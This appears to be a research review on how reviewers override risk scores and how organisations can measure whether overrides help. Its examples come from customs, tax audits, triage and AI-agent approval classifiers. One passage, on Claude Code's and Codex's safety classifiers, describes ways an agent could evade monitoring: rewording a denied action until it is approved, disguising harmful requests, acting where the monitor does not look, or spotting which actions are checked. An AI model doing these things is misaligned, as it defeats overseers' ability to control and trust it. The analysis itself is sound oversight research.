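*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that triages emergency patients and defers some of them to a clinician. The model's confidence depends on whether measurements are missing and whether the clinical notes and the other data indicate the same urgency. Training penalizes the model more for underestimating a patient's urgency than for overestimating it, but includes no corresponding penalty for mistakes by the clinician who receives the deferred patients.

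In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) used agreement between two language models to measure confidence. The models sorted 300 messages from patients into four levels, from self-care to emergency. The system accepted a level if both models chose it, and otherwise sent the message to a person. People received 32% to 43% of the messages, depending on the pair of models.

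When two models agreed, their answer was right only 54% to 60% of the time. The most accurate pair agreed on 64% of the messages and was wrong on two-fifths of those. So even if a person handled every other message perfectly, about a quarter of all patients would still get the wrong triage level, and no reviewer would have seen their messages. Agreement on "urgent" was right about a quarter of the time, though agreement on self-care was much more reliable. The models were small, and current ones may do better. The answers used to score them are also open to question, since two researchers set them by revising another model's labels, and no clinician confirmed them.

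*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) counts errors in a way that assumes a perfect reviewer. Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, used a system to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 1,000 cases. The tuned system decided only 14% of the cases itself, with 96.8% accuracy. The paper counts 96.3% of the system's would-be errors as "caught" because those cases were sent to a person.

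Sending 86% of the cases to a person at random would have caught 86% of the errors by this definition. The untuned version did hardly better than chance, sending 71% of cases to people and catching 72% of its errors. The tuned version is an improvement, but the final number of errors depends on the reviewer's decisions. Saka's rates imply about 135 would-be errors per 1,000 cases, of which the system misses 5 and sends 130 to a reviewer. If the reviewer corrects 80% of those and wrongly changes 5% of the roughly 730 correct predictions she also sees, about 67 errors will remain, rather than the 5 that would remain if she made no mistakes. These results for 1,000 cases also come from a system that scored word frequencies, while language models scored only 200 cases.

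All three studies tested routing on past records, so no clinician or lawyer could take back a case routed to the model or return one it had deferred. The studies provide no evidence about whether overriding the routing would help. A system that hides its confident decisions from people would also prevent most upward overrides, as the FDA's software does for food it releases without manual review.

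### When the overrider is also a model

In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) studied a queue in which one model could overrule another. Before writing a systematic review of medical evidence, researchers screen the titles and abstracts of hundreds or thousands of papers to decide which to read in full. In this experiment, a small classifier labelled each paper "include", "exclude" or "maybe". A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, then made the decision and was told it could disagree with the label.

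The language model disagreed with the classifier's label on 55% of papers when given that label and the classifier's confidence. The rate ranged from 35% to 71% across eight sets of papers. Some of this disagreement probably arose because the language model could answer only "include" or "exclude", so any "maybe" from the classifier would count as a disagreement. The classifier labeled about 15% of papers "maybe".

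The 55% "override rate" seems to mostly reflect differences in how the two models read papers, rather than how the language model reacted to the labels. In another version, the language model made each decision before seeing the label, and saw the label afterwards only if its answer had sounded unsure. This happened for 22% of papers, and it never changed its decision. Its decisions still conflicted with the labels on 52.5% of papers, almost as often as when it saw the labels first. An agency could also mistake disagreements for overrides if it counted every difference between a score and a reviewer's decision without checking that the reviewer had seen the score.

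The label and confidence together helped a little, letting a team save 5 percentage points more of the screening work while still finding 95% of the relevant papers. But this result covers all the papers, including those on which the models agreed, so we can't tell from it how often the language model was right to overrule the label.

Claude Code's classifier is a more useful test, because Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates before and after a second review. In the first stage, a model gives a quick yes-or-no answer under instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. Only flagged actions reach the second stage, so all overrides there are downward.

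| | First stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct blocks of real overeager actions. The likelihood ratio of a block rose from about 11 to about 200. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the second stage would prevent roughly 800 false alarms and let through one more dangerous action. That is probably a good trade if the action deletes a scratch file, but perhaps not if it deletes a customer database. The estimate is rough because the rise in the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% amounts to only about five of the 52 real overeager actions.

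Those 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

A second look changed most decisions in one study and none in the other. In the screening study, the model was asked to reconsider after it had already given a reason for its decision. Claude Code's first stage gives no reasons and is designed to block too much, so there is more for a second look to correct.

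### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between the score and the reviewer is weaker evidence that an answer is safe when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly marks 20% of problems as harmless. Both will miss only 4% of problems if their mistakes are unrelated, but they could both miss as many as 20% if the same features lead both to err.

The published counts from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands imply that testers rejected 137 of the 937 commands the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 it allowed (5%). If testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have rejected about 16 of those 116. Some commands were probably harder for both testers and the classifier to recognize as dangerous. Using both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone.

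The errors of the models that sorted patients' messages overlapped even more. The most accurate pair gave the same wrong answer to about 26% of all messages. If their errors had been unrelated and spread evenly over the three wrong levels, this would have happened for at most about 13%. Patients often leave out how severe a symptom is or how it has changed, so two models reading the same message lack the same facts. A nurse who read only that message would lack them too, so her agreement with a model would be weaker evidence that it was right than it seemed.

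Shared mistakes can also affect the standard a developer uses to judge its software. OpenAI tested its reviewing agent on requests that users had approved, and the agent approved 99.1% of them. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that users approve commands they don't fully understand, so some of those approvals could be mistakes that the user and the agent both made.

Human reviewers are likely to help most when they have information the software lacks, as with Senegal's tax inspectors. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows for certain what she meant, so her review is likely to help in such cases, provided she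 reads the approval request.

### What carries over from government agencies

The displacement rule and the selective labels problem apply to any queue, including one of shell commands. The effects found in customs or child protection may not be the same size when people review AI actions, partly because the pace of work differs. Child-protection teams met to discuss each family, and a score may have helped by leaving them more time for the new allegation. A developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day in the middle of other work. A risk score on each request might save her little time, or give her another reason to approve quickly.

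AI systems also change faster than most agencies' procedures. During a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research tested Claude Code's classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A customs service might spend a year measuring how often waived shipments have problems. If a software company spent a year measuring how often its users' overrides have problems, it might replace both the agent and the classifier in that time, and the measured rates could be misleading.

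Finally, a coding agent responds to a denial, whereas the contents of a container don't change when an officer decides to open it. When Codex is denied, it receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround, and the software interrupts it after three denials in a row. Denials will make later requests safer if the agent then finds safer methods, but more dangerous actions will be approved if it rewords the same action until the reviewer accepts it. The approval rate could be 99% in either case, so it can't show which is happening.

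The agent can also influence the evidence. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier so the agent can't argue for a bad action. OpenAI's reviewing agent sees the messages Codex shows the user, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewing agent doesn't look. A clean record among such a model's reviewed actions would be poor evidence about its unreviewed ones. Even random checks could mislead if the model could tell which actions would be checked.

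## How can an organisation find out whether its overrides help?

The most dependable way is to fully examine a random sample of the items reviewers waived and compare their problem rate with that of the items reviewers brought in. Ordinary records aren't enough, because nobody finds out whether a waived item had a problem. Statistical methods can draw some evidence from those records, but they need many items and rely on assumptions that overrides often violate.

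### Two offices with the same records

Suppose two customs offices each receive 1,000 high-scored declarations in a month. In both, reviewers waive 200, and officers examine the other 800 and find 96 problems. In the first office, the 200 waived declarations contain 6 problems, so the reviewers mostly removed false alarms. In the second, they contain 40, so the reviewers waived declarations that were more likely to have problems than the ones they kept. The first office has a weaker score but better reviewers. Both offices have identical records, though, and collecting more months of the same records wouldn't distinguish them.

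This is the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes it for bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether he would fail to return. Medical researchers met the problem much earlier and call it verification bias, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts. Their estimate of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors confirm the disease only in patients they chose for a definitive test. The problem also affects AI tools meant to improve on human decisions. The data for judging such a tool come from those same decisions, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

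An office can use its records of what officers found to work out what it would have lost by waiving more declarations, but not what it would have gained by waiving fewer.

### What a score learns from an edited queue

Many organisations retrain their scores on past findings, and the result depends on how the software treats waived items. Suppose the score flags 250 declarations of used car parts in a month, and 30 of them (12%) have problems, the same rate as among the other 750 flagged declarations. Reviewers waive 200 of the car parts declarations out of habit, without being able to tell which have problems, and waive nothing else. Officers examine the remaining 50 and find 6 problems.

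If the software stores waived declarations as harmless, it calculates a problem rate for car parts of 6 in 250, or 2.4%. If the office examines only goods with an estimated rate of at least 5%, car parts move to the low lane, nobody examines them, and the next month's estimate is zero. The score now catches 90 of the month's 200 problems instead of 120, so its sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 45%.

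In the records, the retraining would look like an improvement. With waived declarations counted as harmless, the old score flagged 1,000 declarations and found 96 problems, a hit rate of 9.6%. The new one flags 750 and finds 90, a hit rate of 12%, and it catches 94% of the problems on record. The waivers also disappear from the monthly report, because the new score doesn't flag any car parts. For the same reason, a manager could no longer find another 24 problems a month by banning these waivers, as was possible before the retraining.

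Laporte's *Risk management systems* describes tests for a scoring system that Senegal's customs service was planning in 2011. The method marked a declaration 1 if officers had recorded an infraction and 0 otherwise, even if nobody had inspected it. An importer's risk was the share of its declarations marked 1. If an importer had 100 declarations, and officers inspected 10 and found infractions in 2, its risk would be 2%, even though 20% of the inspected declarations had infractions. One version of the score caught 96.6% of recorded infractions while selecting 20.6% of declarations. Its share of all infractions could be lower if officers had rarely inspected the importers rated safe.

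Dropping the waived declarations from the data instead gives 6 in 50, or 12%, which is correct only because the reviewers chose blindly. If they had been well informed, and the 200 waived declarations had contained only 6 of the 30 problems, the other 50 would have contained 24. The score's estimate for car parts would then be 48%, four times the true rate. If the waivers had been adverse and included 29 of the 30 problems, the estimate would be 2%.

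De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that a model trained on examined cases estimates how likely a problem is among the cases people chose to examine, not among all cases. The usual correction gives more weight to examined cases that resemble many unexamined ones, so each of the 50 car-part declarations would count as five. This correction fails if reviewers relied on information missing from the data, and it is impossible if they waived the whole category.

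Testing the retrained score only on examined cases may not reveal the damage. De-Arteaga and colleagues took records from the Allegheny hotline and altered the outcomes so that workers were always right when they confidently screened out a child. A model trained only on investigated children did badly on the ones workers had confidently screened out, but this showed up only when the test included those children. With the county's real outcomes, the researchers found little difference, probably because workers confidently screened out few cases.

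One remedy was to treat the human decision as correct, but only where people almost always agree. If the chance that workers would investigate a case was below 5%, the software recorded it as harmless. A score trained this way can learn experts' shared mistakes as well as their knowledge. If reviewers waived all 250 car-part declarations out of habit, the score would learn to rate car parts as safe. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a later version of the idea, which did best in every simulated pattern of expert bias except the one known to make it fail.

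An examiner's finding is also a judgement and can be wrong. If officers catch 75% of problems in every kind of goods, the score's estimated rates will be too low, but it will still rank the goods correctly. If they catch 25% of problems in car parts and 90% elsewhere, car parts with a true rate of 12% will appear to have a rate of 3%, while other goods with the same true rate will appear to have a rate of 10.8%. Car parts would again fall below the 5% threshold, even with no waivers.

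A score can also go wrong when nobody overrides it. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) studied insurers who always investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. In their simulations, this could leave the insurer with a wrong picture of fraud no matter how long it continued. The researchers propose choosing claims at random in proportion to the prediction, so that a claim rated 20% is ten times as likely to be investigated as one rated 2%, but the lower-rated claim may still be chosen. With this method, the insurer appeared to learn the right pattern, though the researchers only conjecture when this would hold in general.

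They also prove that the insurer can update its model as if it had picked claims purely at random, provided the choice depends only on recorded data. An override based on a reviewer's private knowledge would break that condition.

### Drawing a random check sample

A random check sample removes the reviewer's choice from a small share of cases. It works as follows:

1. The software keeps the original score and the override as separate fields, for the reasons given earlier, so that every item belongs to one of four groups.
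2. Once the reviewer has decided, but before anything is released, the software picks items by chance from every group, each with a known probability.
3. Someone who can see neither the score nor the override fully examines those items, mixed in with ordinary work.
4. The analyst divides each finding by the item's probability of being examined.

The order of the first steps matters because reviewers who knew which items would be checked could take more care over them. The next table applies the method to the informed swap from the 10,000-declaration example, assuming that examiners make no errors and that the randomly drawn items are exactly representative.

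| Group | Declarations | Chance of examination | Problems found | Estimated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, kept | 800 | 1 | 114 | 114 |
| High score, waived | 200 | 1/2 | 3 | 6 |
| Low score, brought in | 200 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Low score, left alone | 8,800 | 1/20 | 3 | 60 |

Officers found 140 problems in 1,540 examinations, an unweighted rate of 9.1%. Weighting the results gives the correct estimate of 200 problems in 10,000 declarations, or 2%.

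Officers examine the declarations in the first and third rows anyway, but their expectations can affect what they report. The office should therefore have some of these declarations examined blind too before comparing them with the waived ones.

Sampled items can be grouped correctly only if the records are accurate, and CBP's records of waivers often weren't. To catch informal overrides, an agency could sample from everything the score selected, including items with no recorded action, and count it as a finding when nobody can produce a sampled item.

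The example requires 540 extra examinations, which is more than half a month's capacity, or 45 slots a month if spread over a year. If those slots would otherwise have gone to declarations with the queue's average problem rate, the office would lose about five findings a month. It would lose fewer if it dropped its least promising examinations.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose officers check 100 waived declarations and find problems in 3. The exact 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. If they find problems in 12, it runs from 6.4% to 20%.

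The office should compare these ranges with the 10% problem rate among the declarations that reviewers brought in, following the displacement rule. With 3 problems, even the top of the range is below 10%, so the swap very probably helped. With 12, the office can't tell whether the reviewers chose slightly well, no better than chance, or nearly as badly as in the adverse swap. Finding 48 problems in 400 checks would narrow the range to about 9% to 16%, which still includes 10%.

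The two ranges overlap, but the results are different enough to be useful. If two offices' waivers had the same true problem rate, a gap as large as 3 against 12 would occur only about 3% of the time.

A hundred checks tell an office much less about low-scored declarations. If 0.9% of them have problems, there is a 40% chance that 100 checks will find none at all. Finding none would fit any true rate up to 3.6%, which in a lane of 9,000 means more than 300 problems when there are really 80. The number of checks needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a fraction *r* of its value is about

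*n* = 3.84 × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *r*²)

To estimate the problem rate to within half of its true value, an office needs about 113 checks if the rate is 12%, but about 1,700 if it is 0.9%. The 3 problems found in 440 low-scored declarations in the table could therefore represent between about 12 and 175 problems, so the queue's sensitivity could be anywhere from 43% to 88%.

The office would do better to measure the waived and brought-in groups directly than to judge upward overrides by whether they make the low lane cleaner. Reliably detecting a fall from 0.9% to 0.7% in the low lane would take about 31,000 checks before the change and as many after it. The office can still use the low-lane sample to look for large surprises, such as a category of goods that nobody has examined for a year.

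### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

An office that makes no random checks can sometimes learn about waivers by comparing its reviewers. Suppose software assigns high-scored declarations to two reviewers at random, 1,000 each, so each should receive about 120 problems. The strict reviewer waives 100, and officers find 117 problems in the rest. The lenient one waives 300, and officers find 105. The lenient reviewer's 200 extra waivers therefore seem to have let 12 problems through, a rate of 6%, although nobody examined those declarations.

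This is an instrumental-variable method, like the one used for valuation advice in Madagascar, with the choice of reviewer as the instrument. It needs a lot of data. If each reviewer handles 1,000 declarations, chance differences between the two caseloads are so large that the true figure behind the 6% estimate could be anything up to about 20%. With 10,000 each, the range would be roughly 2% to 10%, about as precise as the result from examining 100 waived declarations.

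The method assumes that the lenient reviewer waives everything the strict one would waive, and more. If they also differ in skill, the answer can be badly wrong. Suppose the strict reviewer waives 100 declarations at random, including 12 with problems, while the lenient one waives 300 carefully chosen declarations, including only 9 with problems. Officers then find 108 problems among the strict reviewer's remaining declarations and 111 among the lenient reviewer's, so the 200 additional waivers appear to have a problem rate of −1.5%. The error is obvious here because a negative rate is impossible, but a smaller difference in skill would produce a plausible rate that is just as meaningless.

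The assignment also has to be random in practice, which it wasn't at Toamasina. Nor can the comparison assess declarations that even the strictest reviewer waives. If every reviewer trusts the same dishonest importer, they will all release that importer's goods, and comparing lenient reviewers with strict ones won't show whether those goods should have been inspected.

Researchers have tried to relax these assumptions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) derives conditions under which such comparisons give an exact answer, but describes those conditions as too strong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a range of possible answers when the decision-maker saw something the data don't include. For overrides, a range is usually the most the data can justify, since the main reason for allowing them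 is that people may know things the data don't include.

### Comparing hit rates at the margin

An office can also check whether it is using its last few examinations well. If problems are more common among the least suspicious declarations it brings in than among the least suspicious high-scored ones it keeps, it should bring in more and keep fewer. Economists have used similar reasoning to look for racial bias in police searches of cars.

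Average hit rates can be misleading. Suppose reviewers add 200 low-scored declarations to the queue and find problems in 20 of them, or 10%. The 100 they suspected most contain 18 of the problems, and the other 100 contain 2. Among the high-scored declarations that stayed in the queue, the 100 with the lowest scores contain 5. The office should make fewer upward overrides, because the 100 least suspected had a hit rate of only 2%, compared with 5% for the lowest-scored declarations that stayed, even though the average for all 200 overrides was twice that 5%.

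To find the margin, an office has to know which overrides the reviewer was least sure about. The score ranks the high-scored declarations, but to rank the overrides, reviewers would have to record how confident they were in each one before anyone examined the goods. If reviewers bring in more declarations when they have spare capacity, an office could also compare busy and quiet weeks, though the traffic may differ between those weeks too.

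Battaglini and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they replaced the least promising tenth of Italian tax audits. They had no random audits, so they had to correct for officials having chosen every case their algorithm learned from.

Hit rates at the margin provide no direct evidence about waived items, and they can mislead if officers examine brought-in declarations more thoroughly than high-scored ones.

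### Where customs researchers get the missing answers

Most customs services inspect too few goods to test these methods on their own records. Researchers working with the World Customs Organization instead obtained data from African countries that had inspected nearly all their imports. Because almost every declaration had an inspection result, they could simulate what a service would have learned from inspecting fewer imports.

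Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, simulated customs inspections in three countries over four or five years. Each week a model chose 10% of declarations to inspect, then retrained on the findings from only those inspections. One version always chose the declarations with the highest scores, while another chose a tenth of its inspections at random. The table shows the additional revenue each version collected, as a share of the most that the same number of inspections could have raised.

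| Country | Highest scores only | With a tenth chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

The random inspections covered only 1% of declarations and should have directly raised only about 1% of the revenue, so most of the gain in country T must have come from what the model learned from them. Trade there had changed quickly. For one type of goods, the main source country changed within a few years, and a model that selected only declarations it already rated as suspicious was slow to adjust.

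Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, repeated the exercise with a different model and a fourth country. The best share of random inspections was 20% in the added country and 10% in country T, but zero in the other two, where fraud patterns were steadier. Kim and colleagues had instead reported small gains in those two countries. Together, the results suggest that random inspections do little to improve the score's performance when trade is stable. By the last six months in country T, the model that always chose the highest scores was no more precise than random selection. Among new importers there, it collected 1.1% of the achievable revenue, compared with 13.2% for a version that adjusted the random share as trade changed.

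No reviewer overrode the selections in these simulations, so they show that random inspections help keep a score up to date, but not whether they help judge waivers. The simulations also assume that the original inspections were accurate.

Other researchers try to work with fewer findings. Singh, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *GraphFC*, report that about 40% of 90 countries physically inspected less than 5% of declarations. They trained ordinary models on part of a fully inspected dataset, and performance fell sharply when findings were available for less than 30% of declarations. Their method links declarations that share an importer or a product code, so it can also learn from uninspected ones. It caught up to three and a half times as much fraud as the best earlier model.

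But in the test of ordinary models, the researchers removed findings at random, whereas waivers remove them selectively. If reviewers waive everything from one importer, the linked declarations have no findings either, so the method has no data from which to estimate the missing ones.

A service can also look for evidence outside its own inspections. *Predicting Customs Fraud Using Machine Learning and Mirror Analysis in Togo* combines a model with mirror analysis, which compares what importers declared with what the exporting countries recorded. This comparison could raise suspicions about a waived category of goods even after they have gone, though the records can also differ for innocent reasons.

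### Pakistan's random tax audits

Pakistan's revenue authority ran an unusually large set of random audits almost by accident. Taxpayers had gone to court over the secret criteria it used to choose whom to audit, and while the cases were pending, it chose by computer ballot instead.

Lacoste and Farooq (2026), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, used the results to predict how much an audit of any given taxpayer would bring in. An earlier draft, *Optimizing Policy Targeting with Machine Learning* (2024), put the number of audits at about 31,000 a year, among 2.8 million tax filers. Because the cases in 2014 and 2015 were chosen at random, the models could learn about taxpayers whom officials would never have selected.

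The researchers applied the models to later years, when officials were again choosing some or all of the audits. They estimate that the actual programme lost about $1,700 per audit after costs, while the models' selection would have gained about $2,800. According to Lacoste and Farooq's conference poster, the authority raised $0.21 for every dollar it spent on audits in 2016, compared with a predicted $3.59 under the models' selection. The second figure in each pair is a forecast, since nobody carried out the audits the models would have chosen. The comparison also covers the whole method of selection, so it doesn't isolate the effect of officials overriding a score.

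Their measure of success includes the taxpayer's later payments as well as what an audit finds. They report that choosing audits for immediate recovery does worse than choosing them for their long-term effect. On the poster they suggest that discovering a lot of evasion can push people out of the tax system. An office that judged overrides only by problems found would miss such effects. The size of any long-term effect is uncertain, though, because Best found no evidence in *A Bird in the Hand*, a study of random audits in Pakistan, that the probability of an audit changed taxpayers' behaviour.

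Estimates of how many audited taxpayers were evading also differ. The 2024 draft reports 80% of firms over three years of random audits, while Best reports unpaid tax in a third of cases. The two figures may cover different taxes or use different definitions of evasion. The authority recovered only 22% of the unpaid tax that auditors found, so the selection method that finds the most evasion may not collect the most money.

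## Which rules for overriding keep the score informative?

Nobody appears to have run a trial comparing groups of reviewers under different override rules, so the case for any rule rests on argument or on studies of something slightly different.

| Rule | Main cost | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free discretion | The agency can't tell which kinds of override to stop | A trial of access to an advisory score |
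| Written reason | Discourages good overrides as well as bad ones | Argument, plus audits showing how it can fail |
| Supervisor's approval | Delay and a second person's time | Argument, plus the same audits |
| Cap on overrides | Blocks good overrides once the limit is reached | Argument alone |
| Reserved share for reviewers' picks | Uses slots even when nothing looks suspicious | Senegal's divided audit programme |
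| First judgement before the score | The score may have little influence | Recordings of one county's meetings |

The most promising combination of rules reserves part of the queue for reviewers' own picks and requires a brief reason for every decision, whether or not it follows the score. An agency would still need to check a random sample, because forms and signatures can't show whether a waived shipment was harmless.

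### Free discretion

Under free discretion, reviewers see the score and then decide for themselves. The best evidence for this approach is Grimon and Mills's trial, in which children had fewer injuries when child-protection teams could see the score, even though the teams were free to ignore it. But the trial didn't compare free discretion with a stricter rule.

Customs services have more reason to worry about discretion. The 2018 successor to Holler's handbook cites World Customs Organization research finding that risk management is often ad hoc, for instance when it depends on an officer "who may or may not be looking for a bribe". Free discretion also leaves no record of why officers waived shipments, so an agency that discovers problems with many of them won't know whether the cause is misplaced trust in certain importers, misread documents or something else.

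### When only disagreement needs a reason

Requiring a written reason makes the reviewer justify the override to herself and gives an auditor something to read. It also takes time, which should mostly discourage the overrides she is least sure about. But the person who writes the reason often isn't the one who benefits from the override. Suppose a targeter could save the enforcement team an hour by spending two minutes explaining why a container is harmless. The explanation takes up her time and saves only theirs, so she may let the examination go ahead even though she is confident it will find nothing.

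If reviewers have to explain only their disagreements, agreement also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers think 200 of 1,000 high-scored declarations should be waived, but having to fill in an explanation form deters them from half of those waivers. They now follow the score 90% of the time instead of 80%. A manager could conclude that the score has improved, even though only the paperwork has changed.

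An agency may have good reason to make overriding the score harder in one direction than the other. CBP requires an approved reason for waiving a high-risk shipment but lets targeters hold lower-risk ones at their discretion, which makes sense if a missed weapon is much worse than a wasted examination. Making overrides harder in both directions is more difficult to defend, because it makes the score's mistakes harder to correct, whether it rates a shipment too high or too low.

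The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool appears to work this way. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained internal documents through freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation if they reject one of the tool's recommendations but not if they accept it. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection, so a mistaken acceptance must be corrected sooner.

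Privacy International argues that these features push officials towards accepting, especially when they face targets and backlogs. Computer Weekly reported in August 2025 that the group had made the same argument about "design nudges" in a 94-page complaint. The argument is plausible, but it is inferred from the tool's design. Testing it would require comparing acceptance rates with and without the requirement to explain, and Privacy International's account doesn't include any acceptance rates.

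People also disagree about how close a recommendation comes to being a decision. In a response quoted by the UK's information regulator, the ICO, the Home Office describes the tool's rules as recommending what "the next immigration action to be considered could be", which saves staff from searching for the next case. On that description, an official who accepts a recommendation has only agreed to look at a case. Privacy International says the training materials mention recommendations about deportation and bail conditions. *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, an October 2026 UA.News article relaying a report in The Guardian, quoted the department's position that AI does not replace human decisions. That may be true, but an official with the final say can still find it easier to agree with the recommendation.

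The simplest remedy is to require the same effort for both answers. Writing a two-minute reason for all 1,000 declarations would take over 33 hours, compared with under 7 hours for the 200 waivers alone, but choosing a reason from a list in ten seconds would take less than 3 hours for all 1,000. The agency could then ask for a fuller explanation of a few decisions picked at random, provided agreements and disagreements were equally likely to be picked. Reviewers may still click the first reason without thinking, but they could do so whether they agreed or disagreed.

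### What a supervisor can add

Requiring a supervisor's approval adds a second check on each override. How much this helps depends on how good the overrides already are. Suppose a supervisor rejects half of the waivers that would release a problem and a tenth of the harmless ones. In the informed swap, where 6 of the 200 waived declarations have problems, she sends about 22 back for examination and catches 3 problems. In the adverse swap, where 40 do, she sends back 36 and catches 20. At five minutes a request, the work takes her about 17 hours in both cases.

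Requiring a supervisor's approval assumes that she can recognise a bad waiver. If she sees only the reviewer's explanation, she has no independent evidence about the goods. CBP's targeting units required approval, but supervisors had no common definition of the standard exceptions to apply. At Toamasina, the port manager's own reassignments favoured some suspicious pairings, so his approval would have offered little protection.

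A supervisor who has to approve hundreds of routine waivers will probably start approving them by habit. Approval therefore seems most useful for high-stakes waivers, where the supervisor can look at the documents herself.

### Caps and reserved shares

A cap limits the number of overrides, but reviewers still choose which items to waive. A reserved share sets aside part of the queue for items the reviewers choose. Their picks displace the lowest-scored items in the queue, and no one waives any items.

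Suppose the queue holds 1,000 declarations, as before, and the 100 with the lowest scores include 5 problems. The table shows how many problems the queue would contain if the reviewers' choices were typical of the earlier swaps. Without any overrides, the queue would contain 120 problems.

| Rule | Informed reviewers | Random choices | Adverse choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 200 freely | 134 | 98 | 82 |
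| Cap of 100 swaps | 127 | 109 | 101 |
| 100 reserved slots, no waivers | 125 | 116 | 116 |

The reserved share gives up some of the benefit of informed reviewers, but the most it can remove from the queue is the 5 problems among the lowest-scored declarations. Reviewers who choose the waivers themselves can remove far more, because they may waive the declarations most likely to have problems.

Both rules work better if reviewers can save their allowance for their strongest suspicions. If the best 100 upward picks include 18 problems instead of 10, the cap yields 135 problems and the reserved share 133, about as many as the informed reviewers found with twice as many overrides. But reviewers who decide on shipments one at a time may use up the allowance early or fill leftover slots at the end of the month with shipments they barely suspect. Filling unused slots by score instead would reduce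 that waste.

Another weakness of a cap is that reviewers may need the most overrides when the score is at its worst. During the software fault in Allegheny, a strict cap could have stopped workers from compensating for scores that were too low. An agency that uses a cap should probably investigate the score whenever reviewers reach the cap, and let a manager lift the cap quickly. The override rates of EU countries don't show where to set it, because nobody knows which of those overrides were good.

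The reserved share has better evidence behind it. Senegal's audit programme used something close to it, and the audits inspectors chose uncovered more evasion than those selected by score. But inspectors also controlled how thoroughly they examined each firm, and they chose half of the full audits, a very large share. The Italian estimate that an algorithm could usefully replace the least promising tenth of audits suggests that most of the benefit of discretion comes from reviewers' strongest picks.

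Officers can also abuse a reserved share. An officer who can pull any container out of the green lane can threaten to delay an honest importer. The agency should therefore record a reason for each pick before anyone opens the container, and have a different officer carry out the examination.

### Judging before seeing the score

Under another rule, the reviewer records her own judgement before seeing the score, then makes the final decision. The agency gets an opinion that the score could not have influenced, though both may rest on the same records, and can see how her judgement changed afterwards. Without that first entry, the agency cannot tell from a reviewer's agreement with the score whether she reached the same view independently or followed it.

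Having reviewers judge each case before they see its score takes longer, and the score may then have little influence. In Douglas County, teams discussed each referral before looking at the score, and the score rarely changed their decision. This is only weak evidence that the order matters, because the study didn't test the reverse order.

An agency could test whether seeing the score first affects reviewers' decisions by having them judge a random tenth of items before seeing it. Suppose reviewers waive 20% of high-scored declarations when they see the score first, and 35% when they judge first. With 900 declarations in the first group and 100 in the second, chance would rarely produce such a gap, so the agency could conclude that seeing the score early discourages waivers. To find out whether the discouraged waivers would have been good ones, it would have to examine some of the goods.

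### A minimal override record

An override record can be short, but it should let an analyst reconstruct what the reviewer saw, what she did and what turned out to be true. Here is an invented entry for a waived shipment that fell into the random check sample.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Declaration 48172, shoes |
| Original score | 71 (threshold 60) |
| Model version | 4.2 |
| Assigned lane | Red |
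| Final lane | Green |
| Moved by | Officer 318 |
| Time of move | 9 March 2026, 10:42 |
| Reason | 03: score based on a data error |
| Finding | No problem found; random check by Officer 207, 9 March 2026 |

The software should copy the score into the record at the moment of the override and never update that copy, because scores can change later. In CBP's data, some shipments crossed the high-risk threshold only after they had arrived. The record should also include the model version, since a 71 from one version may not mean the same as a 71 from the next.

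If nobody had examined the shoes, the last field should contain "not examined". Leaving it blank or entering "no problem" could lead someone to count the shipment as harmless when retraining the score. An agency that suspects steering would also need to record how it chose the examining officer.

Every office should use the same definitions for the override reasons, and the list should be short enough for staff to remember. It might include a data error, new information about the shipment, local knowledge of the trader, an examination already done elsewhere, and "other" with a line of text. If reviewers choose "other" for a third of overrides, the list needs revising.

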